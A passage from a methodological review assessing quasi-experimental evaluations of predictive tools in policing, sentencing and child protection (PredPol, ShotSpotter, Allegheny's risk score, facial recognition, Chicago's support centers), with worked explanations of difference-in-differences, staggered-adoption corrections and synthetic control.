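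Virginia gave judges risk scores for use in felony sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) found that the scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. However, judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Lee and colleagues report that judges also used the scores less over time, and that the expected gains in public safety did not appear.

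The Virginia result depends on the assumption that nothing else affected sentences for high-scoring and low-scoring defendants differently when the state adopted the tool. This is easier to believe than that sentences in general would have stayed the same without it. A broad move toward leniency, for example, would have shortened both groups' sentences instead of widening the gap between them. But a new policy aimed at repeat offenders could have produced a similar pattern, because they tend to have high scores.

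### Judges who follow recommendations more often

Judges often depart from the recommendations, and reformers might hope that more compliance would improve results. In the RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges by how often they followed a recommendation to release. About 15% of judges did so less than 40% of the time, and 22% did so more than 70% of the time. Judges with high compliance released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low compliance, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges complied more.

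If the judges saw similar defendants, the comparison suggests that the stricter ones could release many more people without causing a noticeable rise in crime. But the area a judge represents helps to predict how often the judge follows recommendations, so some of the difference between judges could reflect the kinds of cases that arise in each area.

The study provides much less evidence about the tool. A judge who releases nearly everyone will agree with most recommendations to release, even if she never reads them. In Dane County, the judge agreed with 70% of the recommendations before seeing them. Anwar and colleagues conclude that stricter judges could safely follow the recommendations more often. That may be right, but a county could perhaps achieve the same result without buying a risk assessment, by persuading those judges to be more lenient. To separate the effect of the tool from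 the effect of greater leniency, researchers would have to change how strongly a court encourages judges to comply, independently of the judges' own views.

### A change to PredPol's inputs

Police forces usually choose patrol locations because they expect crime there, so places with more patrols tend to have more crime even if patrols reduce it. Jabri (2021) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Policing*, a study of a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. On every day shift, the software gave officers the 24 boxes with the highest predicted risk in each district, each box 500 feet on a side. Officers were supposed to visit them between calls.

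On November 20, 2019, the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for these forecasts. Officers then received a new list of boxes, but PredPol kept calculating the old list in the background. This was in effect an unplanned silent deployment, and it let Jabri see which boxes officers would have received under the old settings. She compared boxes on the old list before the change, when officers received it, with boxes on the old list afterwards, when they did not. Her analysis covers May 2019 to March 2020 and controls for boxes that appeared on both lists, each box's usual level of crime and its recent crimes.

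Delivering a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, counting each box once per shift, or roughly 30% of the average for PredPol boxes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.8 fewer crimes to almost no change. With 24 boxes per shift, the central estimate is about 26 fewer crimes a year in each district. Crime also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so offenders do not seem to have simply moved to those boxes.

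Jabri had no data on where officers went, so she estimated an intention-to-treat effect. She cites a large increase in reports of shots fired in the delivered boxes as indirect evidence of patrols. Officers may have heard the shots, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. PredPol also used these reports to make its forecasts, so the increase could have contributed to a feedback loop.

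The comparison assumes that old-list boxes would have differed from other places by the same amount before and after the change. This assumption could fail for two reasons. First, most of the delivered boxes date from summer and fall, and most of the undelivered ones from late fall and winter. Jabri allows for seasonal changes across each district, but the season could affect the most dangerous blocks differently from the rest. Second, a box on the old list dropped out of the new one partly because it had fewer burglaries than other boxes. Burglary is also one of the outcomes, so the undelivered boxes may have been safer to begin with. That would make the patrols look less effective than they were, unless the controls for past crime fully removed the difference.

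Jabri's results for arrests are more worrying. The table shows arrests for serious violent crime per 1,000 boxes:

| Area and group | Expected without delivery | Change with delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered boxes, white people | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Delivered boxes, Black people | 0.99 | −0.08 |
| Including surrounding boxes, white people | 0.94 | −0.64 |
| Including surrounding boxes, Black people | 1.95 | +0.47 |

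The racial disparity grew mainly because police arrested fewer white people. Neither change for Black people was statistically significant. The difference between the groups' proportional changes was significant in the larger area (p = 0.019) but only weakly so in the boxes (p = 0.085). For traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, there was some evidence that arrests of Black people increased. These arrests were rare, so the effect sizes are very uncertain, but the pattern is a reason for a police force to monitor arrests as well as crime.

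As a check, Jabri also used regression discontinuity to compare boxes that barely made the list with boxes that barely missed it. She did not have PredPol's risk scores, so she trained a neural network to reconstruct them from past crimes. The network correctly predicted whether a box was on the list 92% of the time. This analysis suggested a larger reduction, of about 5 crimes per 1,000 boxes. But it leaves out the boxes that the network misclassified, which are probably concentrated near the cutoff, where data matter most for this method. The agreement between the two methods is therefore only modest support.

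Like the Pittsburgh trial, Jabri's study measures the effect of police patrols in high-risk places. It does not show that PredPol chose better places than an analyst would have.

### Faults in child-protection software

Software faults can create natural experiments too. In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its child-protection hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of entering foster care was high enough, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the displayed score sometimes differed from the correct one.

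Fogliato and colleagues used the glitch to test whether staff followed the score blindly, and found that they did not. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that staff would order an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for calls with the same correct score, displayed without error. Those investigations were more likely to lead to services for the family or to the reopening of an earlier case, which suggests the decisions were sensible. Staff could still see the family's records and had heard the caller's account, so they had other ways to recognize danger.

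The glitch was not random, however. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the characteristics of the case. Wrongly replacing a count with zero changes nothing for a family whose true count is zero, so the errors would have fallen mainly on families with a recorded history, who may have been at greater risk than their scores suggested. The study is therefore good evidence that staff used other information, but it cannot show how much a given change in the score affects their decisions.

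A before-and-after comparison gives some idea of the tool's overall influence. Among calls that met the threshold for a supervisor's approval, the share investigated rose from 65% to 77% after the launch. Among the rest, it fell from 61% to 49%. The rates had been stable for the preceding year and a half, so an existing trend is an unlikely explanation. The racial gap did not change. Staff investigated 68% of calls involving Black children and 59% of other calls before the launch, and 62% and 53% afterwards. Following the score alone would have widened the gap to 66% against 51%.

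Lee and colleagues randomized this situation at a selective US university. They built two equally accurate models to predict which applicants the university would admit, and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet seeing the more favorable score did not noticeably raise an applicant's chance of admission. Random assignment removes the main weakness of the Allegheny study, but officers saw a score for every application, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of having scores at all.

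In another large county, in the western United States, child-protection teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones because of a limitation in the case-management system. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this difference in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* to study the tool's effect after its launch in December 2021. They report that it slightly reduced responses to low-risk referrals and directed more families to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The effects faded even as staff consulted the score more often.

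This comparison assumes that morning and afternoon meetings would have led to the same decisions without the score, which makes the evidence weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that they could not use this design because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon meetings before the launch.

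That assumption is doubtful. Morning and afternoon teams saw referrals with the same average risk, but the referrals differed in their sources and allegations. Morning teams took up 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%. The main regressions, which use a smaller sample, nevertheless associate the tool with a lower rate. Without reliable data from before the launch, nobody can tell how much of the gap between the teams already existed.

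Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether the color of the score mattered, by comparing referrals on either side of the cutoffs between risk categories. Most of the cutoffs made no difference. Moving from "high", in orange, to "very high", in red, led to more investigations, but moving from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly led to fewer responses. With four cutoffs and two outcomes, one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

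### A matched comparison in Chicago

If there is no usable cutoff, date or fault, evaluators can look for untreated people who resemble the treated ones. In 2013 Chicago's police piloted the Strategic Subjects List, which named the 426 people whom an algorithm rated at highest risk of gun violence. Commanders received the names and were supposed to take preventive action. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016) by matching people on the list with others whose records gave them a similar estimated chance of being on it.

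People on the list were no less likely than the matched comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Matching assumes that the records capture every important difference between the two groups. That is hard to believe here, because the list was meant to contain the most endangered people in the city, and few people outside it could have been at equal risk. If those on the list were in more danger to begin with, the comparison could hide a reduction in victimization.

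Saunders and her colleagues suggest that the arrest rate may have been higher because detectives used the list to find suspects in unsolved shootings. Arrests would then have risen even if people on the list had committed no more shootings than the comparison group.

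## Comparing places that adopt at different times

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change over time among non-adopters from the change among adopters, so differences between the groups that stay constant cancel out. Unlike the matched comparison in Chicago, it therefore does not need records of every important difference between the groups.

Suppose some police districts adopt forecasting software and others don't. The table shows average monthly crimes per district:

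| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting districts | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Other districts | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| Difference | 20 | 14 | −6 |

Comparing the districts only after adoption would suggest that the software added 14 crimes a month, but the adopters had more crime to begin with. Comparing the adopters only with their own past would suggest that it prevented 10 a month. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other districts' change from the adopters' change, which gives −10 − (−4) = −6, or 6 fewer crimes a month.

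The adopters' change consists of the software's effect plus whatever change they would have had without it. Subtracting the other districts' change therefore leaves

effect on adopters + (adopters' change without the system − non-adopters' change).

The estimate is right if the part in parentheses is zero. This is the parallel trends assumption, that adopters and non-adopters would have changed by the same amount without the system:

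E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | adopters] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | non-adopters].

Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the software. It also depends on whether the comparison uses numbers of crimes or percentages. The other districts' fall of 4 crimes is a fall of 5%. If crime in the adopting districts would also have fallen by 5%, it would have reached 95, and the software prevented 5 crimes, not 6.

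If districts adopt the software because crime recently spiked, their crime rates will tend to fall anyway through regression to the mean, which violates the parallel trends assumption. Atlanta's comparison of police zones was an informal difference-in-differences and may have had this weakness.

### When early adopters become the comparison group

In a staggered rollout, places adopt at different dates. For years, researchers usually analyzed such rollouts with a two-way fixed effects regression,

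Y_it = α_i + γ_t + βD_it + ε_it,

where α_i is the usual level of place i, γ_t is the change shared by all places at time t, and D_it is 1 once the place has adopted. They read β as the system's effect. This can go badly wrong if the effect changes with time since adoption.

Suppose every place would have had 50 crimes a month without the software. Early adopters start using it in month 2, and its effect grows from −2 to −6. Late adopters start in month 3, when its effect on them is −2.

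| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| Late adopters | 50 | 50 | 48 |

Between months 1 and 2, comparing early with late adopters gives −2, which is correct. But the regression also compares late with early adopters between months 2 and 3, because the early group's status did not change. Crime fell by 2 in the late group and by 4 in the early group, so this comparison gives −2 − (−4) = +2. The software appears to increase crime because the regression treats the early group's growing benefit as a trend that the late group would have shared without the software.

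The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression estimate is a weighted average of all such two-by-two comparisons, as *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) explains. Here the two comparisons get equal weight, so the regression reports an effect of zero. In terms of the three true effects, the estimate is

1 × (−2) + ½ × (−2) − ½ × (−6) = 0.

The early adopters' later effect has a negative weight, so a larger benefit makes the software look worse. If that effect had grown to −8, the estimate would be +1. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), a paper on the risk of overdose deaths, calls this use of treated places a "forbidden comparison" and notes that the estimate can be positive even if every true effect is negative.

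Parallel trends does not justify using already-treated places as a comparison group, because the assumption concerns only what happens without treatment. The effect would also have to stay constant after adoption, according to *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022). This is unlikely to hold for AI systems, because staff may need months to learn a tool, or may lose interest in it, as judges in Travis County perhaps did. The regression understates the benefit if the effect grows over time and exaggerates it if the effect fades.

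*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that negative weights are most likely for places treated for a long time and for periods when most places have adopted. Negative weights are therefore less of a problem when a large group of places never adopts.

### Comparing only with places still untreated

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) proposed a repair that drops the forbidden comparisons. It sorts places into cohorts that adopted on the same date. For the cohort that adopted at date g, the effect at a later date t is

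ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | cohort g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | not yet treated at t].

The comparison group includes places that adopt after t and places that never adopt. Suppose a third group in the example never adopts and stays at 50. The method then recovers all three effects: −2 and −6 for the early cohort, and −2 for the late one.

The evaluator still has to choose how to average these effects. The early cohort's average is −4 and the late cohort's is −2, so giving each cohort equal weight yields −3. Averaging by time since adoption gives −2 for the first month of use and −6 for the second. A chief deciding whether to keep the software may care more about the second-month figure, although it comes only from early adopters.

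The repair can't recover comparisons that the rollout eliminated. Without the third group, no untreated place remains in month 3, so only the first −2 can be estimated. Once a city covers every district, it can no longer measure long-term effects because it has no untreated districts for comparison.

### Event studies and bounds

An event study estimates the gap between adopters and the comparison group in each period before and after adoption, relative to the gap in the last period before adoption. If the two groups had parallel trends, the estimates for the earlier periods should be close to zero. If those estimates were already falling, the estimated effect of the software may include a decline that began before it was adopted.

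Flat estimates before adoption support the assumption but can't prove it. They may be too imprecise to reveal a trend, and another change, such as a new commander, could coincide with adoption of the software.

Rambachan and Roth (2023) developed bounds that show how badly parallel trends would have to fail to change a conclusion. Suppose the estimated effect two months after adoption is −6, and the gap between adopters and the comparison places never moved by more than 1 crime from one month to the next before adoption. If the gap could have drifted that fast after adoption even without the system, the drift could total 2 crimes, so the true effect would lie between −8 and −4, before allowing for chance. The range would reach zero only if the gap could have drifted three times as fast as it ever did before adoption.

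### Gunshot detection in Chicago

ShotSpotter detects gunfire with microphones on buildings and light posts. Machine-learning software classifies the sounds and estimates where they came from, company staff review the recordings, and police go to the scene. Chicago piloted the system on about three square miles in September 2012. It extended coverage to about 60% of the city in ten more phases between February 2017 and May 2018.

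In 2024, criminologists evaluated all eleven phases using monthly police data from 2008 to 2019. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and weighted the comparison districts to resemble the treated ones. In districts with sensors, police recovered about 11% more guns than expected. Fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other gun crimes and calls about shots fired did not change significantly.

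Results varied widely between phases. Fatal shootings rose significantly in three phases, while non-fatal shootings fell in one and rose in three. Across five outcomes and eleven phases, 19 of 55 estimates were significant, compared with about three expected by chance. Most phases covered only one or two districts, so their estimates probably also reflect local events unrelated to the sensors, which makes the averages more reliable than the results for any single phase.

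The most violent districts adopted the sensors first, after a surge in gun violence in 2016. If part of that surge was temporary, shootings would have fallen more in those districts than elsewhere even without the sensors, making the sensors look effective. The study found no reduction despite this possible bias. The null result could still be misleading if, without the sensors, violence in those districts would have kept rising faster than elsewhere.

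Shootings are a fairly reliable outcome measure, because police usually learn of a gunshot victim with or without a sensor. Gun recoveries partly measure police work. Alerts send officers to search for evidence, so officers may find more guns even if gun carrying hasn't fallen. Other efforts to seize guns in the same districts could also have increased recoveries.

### Slower responses to other emergencies

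The sensors also took up officers' time. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, found that for emergency calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer and officers arrived 13% later. The chance of an arrest fell by 9%. In a 2024 draft, they estimated the delays at about one minute for dispatch and two minutes for arrival. Chicago's roughly 70 alerts a day took up about 75 hours of officers' time.

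The draft covers 2016 to 2022, when 12 of the city's 22 police districts got sensors. The usual regression and a method that avoids forbidden comparisons gave similar results, probably in part because the other ten districts never adopted them. Response times showed no clear trend before adoption, and the delays took several months to appear. The average delay remained statistically significant when Topper and Ferrazares allowed for moderate departures from parallel trends.

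When they left out the ten districts without sensors, the estimates stayed positive but were no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample. Another reason is that none of the other twelve districts was still waiting for sensors after May 2018, which left little time to compare districts with and without them, and the effect grew slowly. The main result therefore relies on ten less violent districts to show how response times would have changed in the other twelve without sensors, including during the rise in violence that began in 2020. Leaving out 2020 made little difference, but 2021 and 2022 could have the same problem.

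Many districts installed the sensors and opened support centers with predictive policing software at around the same time, on average 73 days apart. The delays remained when Topper and Ferrazares controlled for the centers' opening dates. Dispatch times rose by 27% on days with below-average staffing and 14% on other days, as one would expect if alerts kept officers busy.

A change in reporting is unlikely to explain the result, since the number of emergency dispatches did not change on adoption and the analysis excludes the alerts. But officers did not record their arrival time in about 45% of cases, so the increase in dispatch times, which have no such gaps, is the more reliable finding.

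Chicago turned off its ShotSpotter sensors in September 2024, which should have shortened response times if the alerts had been causing delays. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that response times fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had had sensors. SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that response times also improved in the rest of the city, and that the figure is not adjusted for this or for the season.

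The vendor has an obvious interest, but both objections are sound. Its monthly figures allow a rough difference-in-differences. Police were on average 0.7 minutes slower in areas with sensors than in other areas from March to August 2024, and 1.7 minutes faster from October to February. That is a relative improvement of 2.4 minutes, not 4.2. Even this assumes that summer slows the police equally in both kinds of area, which is doubtful if gun violence rises in summer. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would be a better test.

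### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced its child-protection score for all hotline calls at once in August 2016, so it had no areas waiting to adopt it. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) instead compares calls involving Black children with calls involving white children. It covers 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate.

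Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate calls involving Black children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points (31%) smaller. The tool scored both groups' calls, so the comparison measures its effect on the gap, but not its effect on the overall investigation rate or on children's safety.

Parallel trends here means the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues point to the opioid crisis as a possible problem, because it mainly affected white communities. If the crisis led to more investigations of white families, the gap would have narrowed even without the tool. A change in who called the hotline could also have narrowed it. Controlling for the type of caller, the allegation and any mention of drugs or alcohol reduced the estimate only slightly, to 2.8 points.

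The event study is less reassuring. Quarterly estimates are noisy, and the gap was unusually small in the quarter used as the baseline, which distorts the estimates both before and after the launch. Yearly estimates show the gap shrinking in 2016 and then growing again. The improvement lasted only among calls with the highest scores, where the gap narrowed by 6 points. The rule that staff need a supervisor's approval to close most of those cases may have mattered more than the score.

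Rittenhouse and colleagues also used a triple difference to study removals of children from their homes. State law requires the county to investigate certain allegations whatever the score, so the tool could not affect the decision to investigate those calls. The racial gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points more among calls where staff had a choice than among calls they had to investigate. This comparison removes any trend that affected both groups equally, but the opioid crisis may have affected them differently. Caregiver substance abuse was alleged in 21.5% of the calls where staff had a choice and only 3.5% of the rest. The estimate was also significant only at the 10% level.

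Fogliato and colleagues had found no change in the racial gap in investigations at the same agency. The two studies evidently count different calls, since staff investigated 44% of calls in one and around 60% in the other. The estimate by Rittenhouse and colleagues also changed between versions, from a 19% reduction in the screening gap in the 2023 draft to a 31% reduction a year later.

The county had contracted two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, to build the tool, and they continued to work with the county on other projects. They disclose this and say that nobody commissioned the analysis. Allegheny was the first agency to use an automated model of this kind. It already had a data warehouse linking child-protection records with court and jail records, so a county with poorer records might get different results.

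### Risk scores in 121 counties

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) studied about a million child-protection investigations in 121 counties that adopted risk scores between 2016 and 2019. Caseworkers saw the scores during an investigation, while deciding whether to confirm that a child had been mistreated. The most common tool flagged children whose predicted chance of another confirmed case within a year was above 50%.

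Eiermann matched each investigation in the year after a county adopted a tool with similar ones from the same county in the year before, and controlled for a linear time trend, funding and poverty. He did not use difference-in-differences because he rejected the assumption of parallel trends, as counties that never adopted a tool differed from adopters in their policies, their caseloads and the families they investigated.

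This avoids a bad comparison group, but anything else that changed in the adopting counties could still bias the estimate. Differences between adopting counties and other counties violate parallel trends only if they would have made outcomes change at different rates even without adoption. Counties that had not yet adopted could also have served as a comparison group, at least for the earlier adopters.

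| Group | Change in confirmed mistreatment, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All children | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.4) |
| White | −0.5 (−1.1 to 0.1) |
| Black | −0.8 (−1.4 to −0.2) |
| Hispanic | −1.2 (−2.0 to −0.4) |
| Tenth of children at highest predicted risk | +2.1 (0.7 to 3.5) |

Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced confirmations among Black and Hispanic children but not among white children. The estimates don't support that contrast, because the effects for Black and white children differ by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The increase among high-risk children is clearer, and it is what one would expect if caseworkers looked harder at flagged families.

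The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the 121 counties belong to only eight states, and states usually chose the tool and the date for all their counties. A new state policy or a highly publicized child death could have led a state to adopt a tool and also changed how caseworkers made decisions in all of its counties at once.

Eiermann argues that adoption did not change who was investigated, because the public heard little about the tools and the scores appeared only after a case was open. This is plausible for the first decision but less convincing for later confirmations, which rose by 1.3 percentage points, because families who have received services are watched more closely. He also advises caution about that increase because of his placebo tests, which treated each county as if it had adopted its tool a year earlier. Both outcomes record what caseworkers concluded, so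 neither measures whether children suffered less abuse.

### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face from a photo or video with a database of known people and returns the closest matches. A study of 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020, summarized in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), found that police adoption of the software reduced felony violence and homicide without widening racial disparities in arrests for violence. Cities that adopted it earlier had larger reductions.

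The researchers used a regression with several sets of fixed effects. Their results suggest that the benefit grows with time, which is when the usual regression fails. But using early adopters as a comparison group while their benefits are growing would make the software look less effective, so these forbidden comparisons are unlikely to explain the reported reduction.

The parallel trends assumption is a bigger worry. Cities that bought the software early may have had more money, or been modernizing their police in other ways, and crime might have fallen faster there even without the software. The larger reductions among early adopters fit that explanation as well as they fit a benefit that grows over time. Changes in how police record crime are a smaller concern for homicide than for most crimes.

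*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about race. Across 1,136 cities in 2016, police use of the software was associated with more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people. The analysis adjusted for recorded differences between cities, but with only one year of data it could not account for lasting, unrecorded differences. The 268-city study could account for these differences, although it covered only arrests for violence.

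The date of adoption can be hard to establish. In an undergraduate thesis, *Facing the Facts*, Taliaferro (2025) notes that police departments often do not disclose their use of facial recognition. When Boston banned the technology, the city said its police had never used it, but documents obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union showed that detectives had. If some supposed non-adopters were secretly using the software, a difference-in-differences study would tend to underestimate its effect.

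Taliaferro therefore studied bans, which have public dates. Eight Massachusetts municipalities banned the software between June 2019 and December 2021. Most types of crime did not change significantly afterwards, though property damage rose and vehicle theft fell. Because the study tested many types of crime, one or two results like these could be due to chance. The bans also overlapped with the pandemic, which may have affected crime differently in Boston than in smaller towns. And a ban would change little where police had rarely used the software, even if the software was effective elsewhere.

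## Synthetic control when few places adopt

If only one district or state adopts a system, the average of all the others may be a poor guide to what would have happened there. Synthetic control instead uses a weighted average of the others, with weights chosen so that the average matches the adopting place before adoption.

The evaluator first chooses a donor pool, the untreated places that can go into the comparison. She then finds the weights that best reproduce the adopting place's record. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to one. If place 1 adopts after period T, the weights w_j on the donors minimize

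Σ_(t≤T) (Y_1t − Σ_j w_j Y_jt)²,

the sum of the squared gaps before adoption. She applies the same weights to the donors' later outcomes, which gives an estimate of the missing Y(0), and subtracts it from the actual outcome.

Suppose a district had 10 shootings in one month and 12 in the next, and then opened a data center for its police. Two-thirds of donor A plus one-third of donor B matches it exactly:

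| | Month 1 | Month 2 | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A (weight ⅔) | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Donor B (weight ⅓) | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Synthetic district | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Actual district | 10 | 12 | 9 |

The estimated effect is 9 − 10, or one fewer shooting. Difference-in-differences would give the two donors equal weight and estimate an effect of −0.5.

Two months are far too few for a real study, because some combination of donors will often match two numbers by luck. A match that lasts through several years of rises and falls is more convincing, since it suggests that the district and its synthetic version respond similarly to events that affect the whole city.

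### Placebo tests

A gap of one shooting is weak evidence of an effect if the method often produces gaps that large where nothing has changed. In a placebo test, the evaluator checks this by treating each donor as if it had adopted the system on the same date, building a synthetic control for it, and measuring the gap after that date.

A donor may have a large gap only because its synthetic control never fitted well. Evaluators therefore usually divide each place's gap by its typical error before adoption. An adopting district with a gap of 2 and an earlier error of 0.5 scores 4, while a donor with a gap of 3 and an earlier error of 3 scores 1. The p-value is the share of all places, including the adopter, that score at least as high as the adopter.

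With 16 donors, the smallest possible p-value from a placebo test is 1/17, or about 0.06, even if the system prevented every shooting. An evaluator needs at least 19 donors to reach 0.05. The test also treats every place as equally likely to have adopted the system, which is wrong if a city chooses its most violent districts.

### When no combination of donors fits

A weighted average can't be higher than the highest donor. Suppose the district had 20 and then 22 shootings in the two months before adoption, and 15 afterwards. The closest match is donor B alone, which had 6 fewer shootings than the district in each of the first two months. Afterwards B has 12, so subtracting B's count from the district's gives an estimated effect of +3, even though the gap between them has halved from 6 to 3.

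Synthetic difference-in-differences deals with this by allowing a constant gap. It gives more weight to donors whose changes over time resemble the adopter's, even if their levels differ, and it can also give more weight to the earlier periods that most resemble the later ones. In this example, shootings rose by 2 before adoption in the district and in both donors, so the donors get equal weight. The gap is 9 in both months before adoption and 4.5 afterwards, for an effect of −4.5. Ordinary difference-in-differences would give the same answer. But if shootings in a third donor had been falling, synthetic difference-in-differences would give that donor little weight, while the ordinary method would weight all three equally.

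Augmented synthetic control instead estimates the error caused by the imperfect match and corrects for it, which can give some donors negative weights. *Evaluating Firearm Violence After New Jersey's Cash Bail Reform* applied this method to the state's 2017 reform, using states that had not reformed pretrial detention as donors. Evidence for Action (2026), a research funding program, reports that gun violence did not change significantly compared with the synthetic state. A simple comparison with the national trend would have suggested that the reform reduced gun violence. New Jersey's firearm deaths fell 12%, from 1,382 in the three years before the reform to 1,219 in the three years after, while the national rate rose by about 8%.

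Evidence for Action takes this as a sign that the reform kept the public safe while the pretrial jail population fell by 44%. The result is reassuring, but with only one adopting state, a non-significant difference may not rule out a meaningful rise. The result also applies to the whole reform, not to the risk assessment alone.

### Chicago's support centers

After homicides in Chicago rose by 58% in 2016, the city opened Strategic Decision Support Centers in its most violent police districts. Districts 7 and 11 got theirs in February 2017, and Districts 6, 9, 10 and 15 followed in March. Each center combined HunchLab's crime forecasts, gunshot sensors, more cameras with easier controls, phones for officers, a civilian crime analyst and a daily planning meeting for the commander. The districts got no additional officers. A center cost about $2 million in its first year.

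In *Policing in Chicago*, a 2019 slide presentation, Max Kapustin, Terrence Neumann and Jens Ludwig of the University of Chicago Crime Lab tried to match District 7 with the 16 districts that had no center. District 7 had too many shootings for ordinary synthetic control to fit well. The researchers then used the smaller police beats within those districts as donors and compared shootings per resident. Some beats were as violent as District 7, so the fit improved.

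Having more donors increases the risk of overfitting, in which the weights reproduce random fluctuations that won't recur. To reduce it, the researchers used penalized weights, which add

λ[α Σ|w_j| + ½(1 − α) Σw_j²]

to the quantity that the weights minimize. The first sum pushes small weights to zero, and the second discourages large ones. A donor keeps a substantial weight only if it improves the match enough to justify the penalty, whose strength is λ. This version drops the rule that weights must add up to one and allows a constant gap, so it can fit an extreme district, but it relies more on the model being right.

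A close match to past data cannot rule out overfitting, so Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig used backdating in a later paper, *Policing and Management* (2022). They built synthetic controls from the earlier part of the 49 months before the first centers opened and tested them on the later part. They tried five methods with various donors and kept the best combination for each outcome. No method was consistently best. For monthly shootings in District 7, the typical error was 27.5% with the best combination and 54% with the worst.

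In the first month, about 8 people were shot in District 7, compared with a predicted 21, a reduction of 62%. The reduction in District 11 was 55%. Ordinary placebo tests gave p-values of 0.095 and 0.083. The second is 1/12, the smallest possible with the 11 donor districts in that comparison.

The reduction did not last. For the six districts together, the difference between actual and predicted shooting victims was:

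| Months included, starting in February 2017 | Difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | −32% |
| 2 | −25% |
| 3 | −21% |
| 6 | −3% |
| 11 | +1% |

Kapustin and colleagues say the effect seemed to weaken. But each row is an average since February, so for a 21% reduction over three months to shrink to 3% over six, shootings from May to July must have been roughly 10–15% above the prediction. Commanders may have lost interest in the new routines, or violence in these districts may vary more with the seasons than in the donors, which would make any synthetic control too high in winter and too low in summer. The result in the first row is also hard to attribute to the centers, because four of the six districts did not have one until March.

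The 21% figure is fragile in other ways. Across all the combinations of methods and donors the researchers tried, the three-month estimate ranged from roughly zero to about −21%, so the published figure is at or near the favorable end. They chose it for its accuracy in backdating, not its size. But its typical monthly error in backdating was 26%, which is larger than the estimated effect, although errors may partly cancel over three months.

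To get more placebo tests, the researchers created 49 additional versions of each donor district by randomly resampling its beats. The three-month reduction then had a p-value of 0.028, whereas the seven original donor districts alone could not have produced one below 1/8. Resampling shows how much results depend on particular beats, but it does not create new districts. If a gang truce reduced shootings throughout a donor district, all 50 versions would show the fall. The p-value therefore probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

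An earlier RAND evaluation estimated that the centers reduced shootings by 8.7% across a larger group of districts. It used the two-way fixed effects regression, despite the staggered rollout. Kapustin and colleagues also found that difference-in-differences poorly predicted shootings in the most violent districts.

### One district out of six

The results for individual districts differ sharply, and most of them also changed between the slides and the paper:

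| District | Shooting incidents, 2019 slides | Shooting victims, 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4% | +8% |
| 7 | −34% | −35% |
| 9 | −15% | +2% |
| 10 | +17% | +27% |
| 11 | −12% | +1% |
| 15 | −10% | +12% |

Only District 7's estimate was statistically significant in either version. In the paper, its p-value was 0.059 (1/17) in the ordinary placebo test, the lowest that test could give, and 0.004 with resampling. The other estimates may have changed partly because incidents and victims are different outcomes, but four of them changed sign, so they are poor evidence of benefit or harm.

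Opening four more centers in March also made the evaluation harder. The city expanded after six weeks because shootings had visibly fallen in the first two districts. The expansion removed the donors that most resembled those districts. Almost no violent areas on Chicago's West Side remained without a center, and prediction errors were generally larger there.

The Crime Lab had a stake in the result because its staff worked as the centers' first analysts and the city paid some of the lab's costs. The researchers disclosed this and showed how their estimates varied with the method, but they did not register an analysis plan in advance.

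### Forecasts, staff and management in Chicago

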